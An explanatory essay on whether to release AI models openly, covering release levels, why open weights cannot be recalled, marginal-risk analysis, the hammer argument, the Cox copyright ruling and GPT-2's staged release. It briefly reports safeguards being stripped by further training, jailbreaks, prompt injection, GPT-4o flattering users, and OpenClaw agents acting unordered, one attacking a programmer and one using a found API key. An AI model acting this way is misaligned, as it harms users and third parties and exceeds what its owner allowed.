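# Whether to release powerful AI tools openly: the arguments for withholding and the cases that test them

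## What builders release and what they can no longer control

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that produces text, images, code or other output on request and has many uses. Developers train it by running a very large body of data through the program and adjusting its billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the output is useful. The weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

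Some companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, as Anthropic does with Claude. Others, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, have published weights for anyone to download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but "open weights" is more exact. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object that "open source" overstates how much the developers disclose, since many of these releases leave out the training data or the full code.

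### The model and the tool built around it

Most people use a model through a tool, such as a chat application, a coding assistant, or an agent (a program in which a model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages). The tool passes the user's request to the model and processes the reply. Model and tool may come from different builders, and a programmer can publish every line of a tool's code while the model behind it stays on a company's servers. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that nearly all of them rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini.

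Publishing an agent can increase risk by letting people do more, even when the underlying model has been on sale for months. A chatbot often does harm through a person who acts on its answer, for instance by running malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can break into a website directly.

### From private use to open code and data

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts AI releases into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. As releases become more open, outsiders can study and adapt the system more, and its builder has less control over it. The table below keeps that order but divides the middle levels a little differently.

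| Option | What outsiders get | What the builder can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private use | At most a description or selected results | Everything, including deleting the model |
| Hosted access | Answers through an application or a programming interface | Monitor use, patch, refuse requests, suspend accounts, withdraw the model |
| Selected access through the builder's servers | The same, for approved users only | The same, with a known list of users |
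| Selected access by download | A copy for approved users | Choose the recipients and hold them to a contract |
| Open weights | A copy for anyone | Publish fixes and warnings, ask websites to delete copies |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and code for anyone | The same as with open weights |

A builder who keeps a model private can change anything about it as long as the weights stay private too, but weights sometimes leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them 12 days after the service was offered.

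Hosted access preserves most of that control while outsiders use the model. Every request passes through the company's servers, so the company can look for abuse and act on it. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that were running an influence operation on social media, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fake dating apps and systems for monitoring dissidents. Anthropic used the cases to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities where it thought appropriate. Outsiders cannot count the operations it missed, however. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals on many subjects, in xAI's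 Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A company that hosts its model can at least fix such a weakness once it learns of it.

Selected access limits the model to approved users, such as researchers or security teams. The builder can cut them off at any time if they use the model through its servers, but if they receive a copy, the builder has to trust them not to pass the weights on, because it cannot fully monitor this. Builders also combine these options over time. In a staged release, they publish in steps and watch for harm after each one. In a defender-first window, they give selected defenders access before anyone else. Builders can stop either plan partway, as long as they have not shared the weights.

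Builders lose the most control when they publish a model's weights. Until then, a developer can update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Afterwards it can do none of these. Publishing the training data and code as well gives up little further control over use, but it helps others rebuild the model. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, names EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OlMo as models released this way. Such releases are unusual. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

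### Why an open-weight release cannot be undone

The weights are a file, and each download puts a full copy on somebody else's machine that the developer cannot take back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and put the model's downloads from Hugging Face, a large website for sharing models, at more than 3 million a month.

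Hugging Face can delete a model from its own pages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but a motivated one can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version, but products built on the old one keep its flaws until their makers switch. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls open release one-directional because a company can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release.

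Safeguards are also easier to remove once the weights are public. Filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs, which anyone running the model on their own machine can leave out. Refusals are trained into the weights, but anyone who has the weights can train them further until the refusals weaken or disappear, with far less effort than the original training took. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open text models that people have altered specifically to disable safeguards. They hold that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removal harder. Once one skilled person has removed them, everyone else can download the altered version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the safeguards of released models as relatively easy to remove. Leaving dangerous material out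 of the training data appears to be among the most durable defences, because the model then has no hidden capability to restore, though a user can still supply such material later.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access, because published weights are of little use to someone without the hardware to run them. For the largest open models, Tse and colleagues think the risk of deliberate alteration lies mainly with well-resourced groups, because running and retraining these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Rented cloud servers lower that barrier for anyone who can pay, and people who get a copy that someone else has altered don't need to retrain it themselves.

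After release, the developer has only a few weak means of control. It can attach licence terms, document the model's dangers, monitor the altered versions that people post publicly, and hide marks in the weights to help trace copies. A determined user can defeat the marks, and licences are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

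### An open-source agent on a hosted model

When an open-source agent calls a hosted model, the model's provider holds most of the control. Many users of OpenClaw, an agent that a single developer published, ran it on Claude under flat-rate subscriptions. On 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped those subscriptions from covering it, and some users faced costs up to 50 times higher, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). In May the company let outside agents back onto its paid plans, with a separate monthly credit for their use, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

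Anthropic's motive for the April decision was cost, but a provider in its position can also refuse dangerous requests or suspend an abusive account. OpenClaw's developer called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers but could do little else about it. An open-source developer can add safer settings to the next version of a tool but can't stop anyone from running the old one.

The provider's control is also incomplete. It covers only the requests that reach the provider's servers, not what else the agent does on the user's machine. A user cut off by one provider can connect the agent to a competitor's model, or to an open-weight model at home, where no company can intervene. How much this matters depends on how good the substitute is. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that open models were roughly four months behind closed ones.

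### Marginal risk

A release adds danger only to the extent that people could not already do the same harm by other means. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this added danger marginal risk and bases a method for judging open models on it. The method considers how much open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or existing technologies, such as web search, already allow.

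Their method has six steps. The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then establishes how much of the harm already happens and what defences society already has. The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models add to the harm. The last two are to ask how easily defences could adapt and to state the assumptions and uncertainties.

In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to publish a model that writes fluent Icelandic, and worries that foreign fraudsters will use it to send fake invoices. If a fraudster sends 1,000 emails written with the new model, 30 recipients try to pay. With an older model that is already free to download, 26 would. The banks stop half of these payments in either case, which leaves 15 losses with the new model and 13 with the old one. The marginal harm of release is therefore 2 losses, but a count that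 ignored the older model and the banks would give 30. If the new model is also so cheap to run that the fraudster sends 10,000 emails instead of 1,000, losses rise to 150 and the marginal harm to 137, although each email is no more convincing than before.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though the gaps did not make them wrong. Kapoor and colleagues provisionally judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable, also provisionally, for sexualised images of real people made without consent, because users could adapt open image models to a particular person and many of the models ran on an ordinary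 laptop or phone.

The conclusion about software flaws now looks dated, because it assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. By 2026 Anthropic was keeping its Mythos model from public release over cybersecurity concerns. An estimate of marginal risk applies only to a particular model at a particular date. The method also leaves out unforeseen harms, and it offers no way to weigh risks against benefits or to account for what is lost by not releasing a model. A series of releases that each add little risk can still add up to a large increase.

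### Benefits and harms of openness

Open weights allow scrutiny that hosted access does not. Some research into how models work internally requires the weights, and outsiders who have them can test a developer's claims without its permission. They can also repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire hosted models. But an open-weight release can still leave the model's data and development history opaque, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* notes.

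Local control matters most to users who cannot send their data elsewhere or cannot rely on a connection. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines and keep patient records there. Mozilla, itself an advocate of openness, describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Open weights also save money, since leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and others can build on that work without repeating it. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that the best open model scored three points below the best closed one on capability and cost 60% as much.

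Openness also spreads power. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will refuse to do, while people who hold a model's weights can set other rules. Smaller firms can also compete in products built on an open model. Kapoor and colleagues concede that the effect is weaker further up the supply chain, because a few companies still dominate specialised chips.

The harms come from much the same properties as the benefits. A fraudster who runs a model at home has as much privacy as a hospital that does the same, and people who can change a model's rules can also remove them. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Harm can also be accidental. A company that trains an open model further on harmless data can weaken its safeguards without noticing, and a flaw in a popular model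 spreads to every product built on it. Tse and colleagues omit loss of human control over AI from their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

Downloaded models can harm the people who run them. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the security firm malspark found five "uncensored" models on Hugging Face that someone had rigged to attack their users. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times, but that figure probably overstates the number of victims. Two of the models accounted for most of the downloads, and copies of those two from before 26 November contained the malware but not the instruction that triggers it.

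## The hammer argument: is the maker of a tool responsible for its misuse?

Builders who publish a powerful AI tool sometimes defend the decision by comparing the tool to a hammer. A carpenter can build a house with a hammer and a murderer can kill with one, and nobody blames the manufacturer for the murder. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The tool has many uses, and most of them are good.
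2. The user chooses what to do with it.
3. Whoever chooses a harmful use answers for the harm.
4. The maker therefore does not answer for the harm and has no need to withhold the tool.

The first three steps are plausible for many tools. The fourth contains two ideas, one about blame after somebody gets hurt and the other about what the maker should do before release. The first three steps are relevant only to blame.

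### Who has used the comparison

Peter Steinberger, the Austrian programmer who created OpenClaw, made the hammer argument in an interview with the news agency AFP in Tokyo in March 2026. When the reporter asked whether he was concerned that people could use his tool for illicit purposes, he said he did worry a bit. He then said that "if you build a hammer… you can hurt yourself" and asked whether people should therefore stop building hammers, as Forster reports in *AI agent future is coming, OpenClaw creator tells AFP*.

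Steinberger was asked about people who set out to do wrong, but his hammer argument was about people who hurt themselves. Releasing a tool is easier to defend in that case, because adults may take risks with their own safety. He had also taken a modest precaution. He told AFP that he had purposely not made OpenClaw simpler to install, so that people would stop and read about the mistakes AI makes and about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read.

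Steinberger faced similar questions from the chairman, Chris Anderson, after his talk at the TED conference in April 2026. An automated summary, Video Highlight's *How I Created OpenClaw, the Breakthrough AI Agent*, records that he acknowledged the concern about recklessness and pointed out that users control the environment their agent runs in. TED's description of the talk quotes him as saying "The lobster is loose, and it's not going back into the tank" (a lobster is OpenClaw's symbol). It may well be too late to withdraw OpenClaw, but that has no bearing on who is responsible for what it does. In a long interview published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, it was the host who put the duty on users, saying that people who control their own data are also responsible for protecting it.

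The hammer comparison is older than AI agents. Noam Chomsky reportedly called technology basically neutral, like a hammer that can build a house or crush a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry has written much the same about algorithms and gives the example of GPS, which the military developed for nuclear missiles and which now helps deliver pizzas. Heyndels (2023) cites both remarks in *Technology and Neutrality* and observes that people more often assert the idea as obvious than argue for it.

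### Andrew Ng's electric motor

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, has given the fullest version of the hammer argument as it applies to AI. He compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng calls the motor a technology and the blender an application, and he wants governments to regulate applications. He first made this argument to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, where he opposed rules that judge a model's risk by the amount of computation used to develop it. He conceded that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but argued that it makes more sense to regulate drones than horsepower because either motor can power an armed drone.

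Ng used the motor analogy again in 2024 to oppose SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced models. The legislature passed the bill in late August (Kohler and Klaus, 2024), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), Ng objected that the bill could make a model's builder liable if somebody else used the model to cause, for instance, $500 million in damage. If lawmakers treated motors that way, he argued, manufacturers would close or make motors too weak to be useful, which would eliminate blenders and dialysis machines as well as bombs. In *Time* that August, he added that manufacturers cannot guarantee that nobody will use a computer to hack a bank or a pencil to write illegal speech.

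The Foundation for American Innovation's *California’s Push to Regulate AI Goes Too Far* makes the same point with a real case. In 2000 a 15-year-old known as MafiaBoy used a personal computer to knock Yahoo, eBay and Amazon offline, and estimates of the damage run from $7.5 million to $1.2 billion. The paper argues that prosecuting Microsoft for this would have been ludicrous.

Ng's argument is more practical than the hammer argument because he is less concerned with who deserves blame than with what a law can sensibly require. He is right that no builder can guarantee a model against misuse, but a law can require something short of a guarantee. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that people take liability for granted in cars, airplanes and medicine (Marcus, in *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047*). His examples show that an industry can survive a duty to take care.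 They don't support full liability for misuse, since carmakers are liable for faulty brakes but hardly ever for crimes committed with their cars.

Ng's distinction is also a weaker defense for an agent than for a model. OpenClaw is a finished program that reads messages and runs commands, which makes it much closer to a blender than to a motor. By Ng's reasoning, it is appropriate to apply safety rules to such a program.

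### Neutrality, blame and precaution

The hammer comparison makes it easy to confuse three claims: that tools are morally neutral, that makers are not to blame for misuse, and that makers have no duty to take precautions. In an essay for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher John Danaher observes that neutrality seems to absolve inventors of responsibility for the harm their creations cause, and also suggests a general policy of free and open innovation. Each of these inferences needs its own argument.

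In *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Pitt defends the view that tools are morally neutral. As Heyndels reconstructs the argument, a tool could contain moral values only if people could observe them in it, and they cannot. Pitt sees bricks and pavement when he looks at roads and bridges, and he asks of the values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?" On this view, values belong to people, and the same object can serve quite different values.

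The best-known example on the other side also involves bridges. In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that the planner Robert Moses had ordered low bridges on Long Island that made it harder to reach places by public transport, and that the design reflected Moses's racial prejudice. Later writers, including Bernward Joerges in 1999, disputed the evidence. Heyndels thinks the dispute counts against Pitt, because historians can investigate what a designer meant a bridge to do. A bridge therefore has a purpose as well as a weight, and people can approve or disapprove of that purpose. City benches with spikes that stop homeless people from sleeping on them are a less disputed case.

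Heyndels has the stronger argument here, because Pitt holds that no tool *can* embody a value, and a single convincing counterexample refutes that. A hammer may still be neutral, but its neutrality doesn't show that an AI agent is neutral too. To judge that, one has to look at what the agent's builder designed it to do and what people mostly do with it.

Even if every tool is neutral, a maker's blame still depends on what the maker knew and did. A shopkeeper who sells a hammer to a man shouting that he will kill his neighbour shares the blame for the killing, although the hammer itself is neutral. The killer's guilt does not clear the shopkeeper, because two people can both be fully to blame for one death.

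Even if the maker is not to blame for misuse, it does not follow that makers need take no precautions. Suppose a developer publishes an agent that deletes files without asking, and 10,000 people install it. In the first month, 50 of them lose important work because they worded an instruction carelessly. Asking for confirmation before each deletion would prevent 45 of those losses and take the developer one afternoon to add. The developer ought to add it, because the losses are foreseeable and the fix takes little work. This holds even if the losses are the users' own fault, given that the program is neutral and each user chose the instruction.

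Makers often escape blame because they took precautions. A pharmacist who checks prescriptions and locks the cupboard is not at fault when a thief breaks in, but that doesn't mean the lock was unnecessary. Heyndels extends the duty to take precautions to harms that nobody intended. His example is a Hewlett-Packard camera that in 2009 tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's. He argues that ignorance can itself be blameworthy, and that people who create new technologies for many users have a great responsibility to assess the possible harm.

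A developer can have a duty to take precautions without having a duty to withhold the tool. The developer in the example can publish the agent with the confirmation step and lose none of its benefits. Withholding is justified only if the remaining harm is serious and no lesser measure would prevent enough of it. Counting good and bad uses is not enough to decide this, since one use in a million can do more harm than the rest do good.

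### Where an AI tool differs from a hammer

Anyone can copy a program for nothing, and a fraudster with one copy can run a thousand, whereas a factory has to make each hammer and a person can swing only one at a time. Ng accepts that reach matters, and wrote in his Senate statement that a company whose chatbot serves 100 million users creates much greater risk than a research project with 100 users, so large organisations should disclose more.

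A defender of the hammer argument can reply that copying a tool multiplies its benefits as well as its harms. If one use in a thousand is harmful, that proportion stays the same however many copies there are. Ng adds that when software flaws become easier to find, defenders gain the advantage because they can fix what they find. This reply holds where attackers and defenders are equally able to use the tool. They are not in Ng's own example of a hostile state using advanced AI against a regional bank. He proposes investing in defence, but that takes time, and the state can download a published tool the day it is released. Copying also makes precautions more valuable, since adding a safer setting takes a developer the same afternoon whether 100 people install the program or a million.

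A hammer adds force to a skill its user already has. Anyone who wants to turn a motor into a guided bomb needs an engineer, but an AI model can supply some of the engineering to a user who asks. *Tech Things*, from the blog 12 Grams of Carbon, uses blackmail as an example. Few people attempt it, partly because digging up a stranger's secrets is hard work and the blackmailer will probably get caught, but an AI agent could do the digging cheaply, tirelessly and almost anonymously.

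Ng answers that advice is only a small part of most difficult tasks. ChatGPT can tell someone how to win an Olympic medal (find a good coach, train hard), but winning one remains very difficult. Likewise, he argued, someone trying to make a biological weapon would still have to do the laboratory work. Libraries and search engines also give knowledge to bad people, and hardly anyone wants to close them. The strength of this answer depends on the task. It has some force for weapons that must be made in a laboratory, at least if the attacker isn't held back by a lack of advice. It is much weaker for blackmail or computer crime, where an AI agent can do most of the work itself. To judge a tool's marginal risk, its builder needs to know whether it supplies the step that used to stop people.

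Unlike a hammer, an agent chooses its own steps, and sometimes nobody expects them. Steinberger told Fridman that he once sent an early version of OpenClaw a voice message, although he had built no support for audio. The agent identified the file type, converted the file, found a key to an OpenAI service on his computer and used that service to transcribe the recording. He was delighted, but the same freedom can produce harm. An OpenClaw agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer, and the agent's owner says he never ordered it. In such a case the user did not choose the harmful use, so the second step of the hammer argument fails.

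The defender can fairly reply that the owner chose to let the agent run unsupervised, much as a dog's owner chooses to let it off the lead, and that calling the program an "agent" lets people shift blame to a machine. Several critics of the AI industry make a similar complaint. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. One can predict what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims, or by asking what its designers built it to do. Salvaggio finds both methods useful but thinks the industry now relies only on the first, which moves accountability away from the design. The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026) likewise holds that agents act within parameters set by people, who must set them correctly.

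These critics are right that a program cannot take the blame in a person's place, but their argument does not clear the maker of responsibility. Salvaggio grants that designers do not control every output, but they set the range of outputs and the conditions under which the system may act. If an agent is only a tool, actions that nobody ordered resemble the head flying off a hammer, and people hold manufacturers responsible for that. The owner and the maker may both have been careless, the owner in supervising the agent and the maker in designing it.

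Unlike a hammer, an AI agent comes with default settings. Its developer decides which files it can open, whose messages it obeys and whether it asks before spending money. Early on, Steinberger connected his own agent to a public chat server before he had built a sandbox, a sealed-off area that limits what a program can reach. He protected the agent by instructing it to listen only to him, and some visitors tried to hack it.

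The defender can reply that users are free to change the settings, and that anyone can remove a safeguard from open-source software. Ng made the same point about the refusals of open models. This is a serious objection to relying on defaults to stop determined criminals, but it is much weaker for the far larger group of people who install a program and never open its settings. The developer chooses their settings for them, and a careful default protects them even if a criminal can switch it off.

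**Users who do not understand the tool.** Even a child can learn the danger of a hammer, but many adults who connect an agent to their email have never heard of prompt injection. Steinberger thought people should understand basics like this before installing OpenClaw, so he left the installation difficult. By his account, "a whole cottage industry of companies" then set out to make it easier. OpenClaw's licence allows this, so this kind of precaution lasts only until someone packages the tool for beginners.

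The usual reply is that adults may use dangerous equipment if they have been fairly warned. A programmer quoted in Willison (2025) compared adopting AI coding tools to moving from hand tools to power tools, which increases both output and the chance of losing a finger. This comparison is better than the hammer, but it implies that makers have obligations. Makers of table saws fit guards and print warnings because they expect some buyers to be careless. With AI agents, the user's consent is also not enough, because an agent working in an inbox handles messages from other people who have not agreed to the risk.

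### Tools for which the argument still succeeds

The hammer argument works for an AI tool if the tool does only what its user orders, the user can see the danger, and the tool gives a wrongdoer little he could not get by other means. For example, a thief could use a speech transcription program on a stolen recording, but he could also type out the words himself, and the developer has no obvious way to prevent this misuse without also blocking legitimate use. The argument works for personal computers for similar reasons. MafiaBoy could have used any manufacturer's computer, and his attack did not depend on a special feature of Microsoft's software.

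The hammer argument only partly applies to general-purpose models. It shows that holding a builder responsible for every crime someone commits with a model would be unreasonable, and Ng's motor example illustrates this well. But it does not excuse the builder from testing the model for dangerous abilities or including safeguards that are easy to add. The argument is weaker still for agents with wide access to a person's files and accounts, because the harm may come from an action that no user chose.

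Even the first step of the hammer argument fails for tools whose main purpose is harmful. Ng does not defend such tools. He calls deepfake pornography made without consent a disgusting application and welcomed the US Senate's vote for a bill against it.

### What the US Supreme Court has ruled on tools with two uses

American copyright law has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because people can use many ordinary products to copy protected works. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony over its Betamax video recorder, which viewers used to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony because the recorder was capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later. This reasoning is close to the first step of the hammer argument, and it set a low bar because Sony did not have to show that lawful uses outweighed unlawful ones.

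*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) added a limit by holding that a company that promotes copyright infringement is liable for its users' resulting infringement, even if its product also has lawful uses. Grokster and another company gave away file-sharing software, which people used mostly to exchange copyrighted music and films. There was evidence that the companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service notorious for piracy. They had also made no effort to filter out protected works, though the Court noted that this alone would not have made them liable.

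These rulings left open whether a company is liable when it knows that particular customers are breaking the law but does nothing to encourage them. In 2018, Sony's music business and other record companies sued Cox Communications, an internet provider with millions of subscribers, arguing that it had kept serving people it knew were infringing copyright. In 2024 a federal appeals court held Cox liable for contributing to the infringement. The court considered it enough to supply a product knowing that the recipient would use it to infringe, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Clarifies Limits of Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*.

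The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 25 March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* explains that a copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways, by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that it offered a service tailored to infringement. Cox had done neither, and internet access has substantial lawful uses. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win because the facts did not establish intent. But she objected that the majority had unnecessarily closed off other grounds for liability that earlier rulings had left open, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2026).

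*Cox* considerably strengthens the position of toolmakers. Before it, a company that kept supplying a known infringer ran a serious legal risk. Now, knowing about the infringement is not enough on its own to make the company liable. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability In Cox* (2026), expects the ruling to have profound implications for online businesses, including AI companies. For example, the developer of a general-purpose image model would not be liable as a contributor merely because some users copy cartoon characters with it, but would be liable, as Grokster was, if it advertised the model for that purpose.

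The ruling is much less useful for deciding whether to release a dangerous tool. It concerns liability for other people's copyright infringement. Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026) explains that Congress has written no specific rule in this area and that the Court has long borrowed from patent law. Almost any tool with a real lawful use would also pass the Court's test, however much harm it does. A program for breaking into computers could pass, because security staff use such programs to test their own systems. The justices decided only whether Cox was liable, not whether it had done as much as it should. If an agent emptied its user's bank account, a negligence claim against the developer would depend on other questions, chiefly whether the developer could have foreseen the loss and what it would have cost to prevent it.

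## GPT-2: a company delays its model and individuals rebuild it

In February 2019 OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version. This decision conflicted with the hammer argument, by which a toolmaker has no need to withhold anything. It was also unusual, because AI researchers normally shared their trained models, as Howard (2019) pointed out the day after the announcement in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*.

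OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on text from 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, could continue an opening sentence or two for a page or more in a matching style. It usually needed a few attempts to produce a good passage, and it made odd mistakes, such as describing fires that burned under water.

### Why OpenAI held the full model back

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people could use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, post abusive or faked content on social media, and produce spam and phishing messages. It published a much smaller version of the model with a technical paper, but withheld the larger versions, the training code and the data.

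OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce its results. It hoped only to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give AI researchers time to discuss the implications. It called the decision an experiment, admitted it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to return to the subject in six months.

The February announcement contained no plan to release the larger models in steps. OpenAI introduced staged release in May, and in November *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) described the whole nine months as a staged release.

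| Date in 2019 | Parameters of the model released | Share of full size | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million (first given as 117 million) | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million (first given as 345 million) | 24% | Sample texts from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | about 50% | Report on risks and benefits, template contract for sharing models |
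| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A better detector, updated report |

In May OpenAI reasoned that many groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million version, so publishing it would add little risk. In August it planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that misuse of the 774-million version or a partner's findings could change that plan. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

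### What OpenAI and its partners measured

Between releases, OpenAI gave four research partners access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at use by extremists, the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection, and the University of Oregon studied bias. The template contract that OpenAI later published let a partner use the model only for agreed, non-commercial research. The partner had to submit papers to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

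**Detection.** OpenAI's simple detector classified a text by the words and pairs of words it contained. On a test where guessing would score 50%, it was 88% accurate on text from the smallest model but only 74% accurate on text from the largest. For the November release, OpenAI built a better detector from RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. This detector caught about 95% of the full model's text.

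A detector that is right 95% of the time can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, and its detector judges 95% of each kind correctly. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 written by people, so people wrote about five in six of the flagged posts. OpenAI estimated in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. At 99.9%, the website would catch 9,990 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 990 others. Someone trying to avoid detection could also train GPT-2 further on a particular kind of text. After OpenAI did this with Amazon reviews, detection based on the original model was right only 76% of the time.

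Middlebury researchers found a use for even a poor detector of machine-written text. They trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist writings, and each version produced propaganda fairly consistent with its sources. In a small test, an existing detector missed most of this text but almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. So if it flags even 1% or 2% of the posts from a network of accounts, investigators have reason to suspect that the network is using a language model.

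**Credibility.** Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her co-author Miles McCain first tested stories that a person had picked from GPT-2's output. In one group of readers, 72% judged these stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Kreps and McCain then removed the human editor and used a program to clean up 300 stories from each of the three larger models. Every story continued the first sentence of a *Times* article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

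The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full one. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it would be with a larger sample. Some readers thought their story might be fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written it. One complained that the story made no sense because it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

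In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI cited the small gap between the two largest models as a reason to publish the full one. The weakness of this argument from marginal risk is that OpenAI had itself published the smaller model in August, so small increases in risk could still add up across releases.

**Misuse.** OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. It saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but nobody writing code to do it. The people discussing misuse understood little about the technology. Their interest, which OpenAI attributed to press coverage of the February announcement, had faded by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues warned that this monitoring could easily miss governments and sophisticated criminal groups, and they knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language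 models.

### Connor Leahy decides not to publish

While OpenAI was studying the full model, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was trying to rebuild it. He had no funding and had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. Google lent him computing power through a programme for researchers, and usually he only had to ask. He estimated in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) that the project took about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money. The final training run lasted around a week, on a machine he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's.

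In early June Leahy announced that he would publish his 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. He had already published a copy slightly larger than OpenAI's 355-million-parameter version. In a long essay he argued, among other things, that releasing the technology might help people deal with misinformation, and he asked readers to tell him where he was wrong.

OpenAI contacted him almost immediately. Leahy spent an hour talking to Jack Clark, its policy director, and the researchers Alec Radford and Jeff Wu. Afterwards he better understood the risks and how much OpenAI had discussed them internally, but he was still not convinced that he should hold back. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Leahy explained this on 13 June in an essay, *The Hacker Learns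 to Trust*, which a post of the same name on the forum LessWrong quotes at length.

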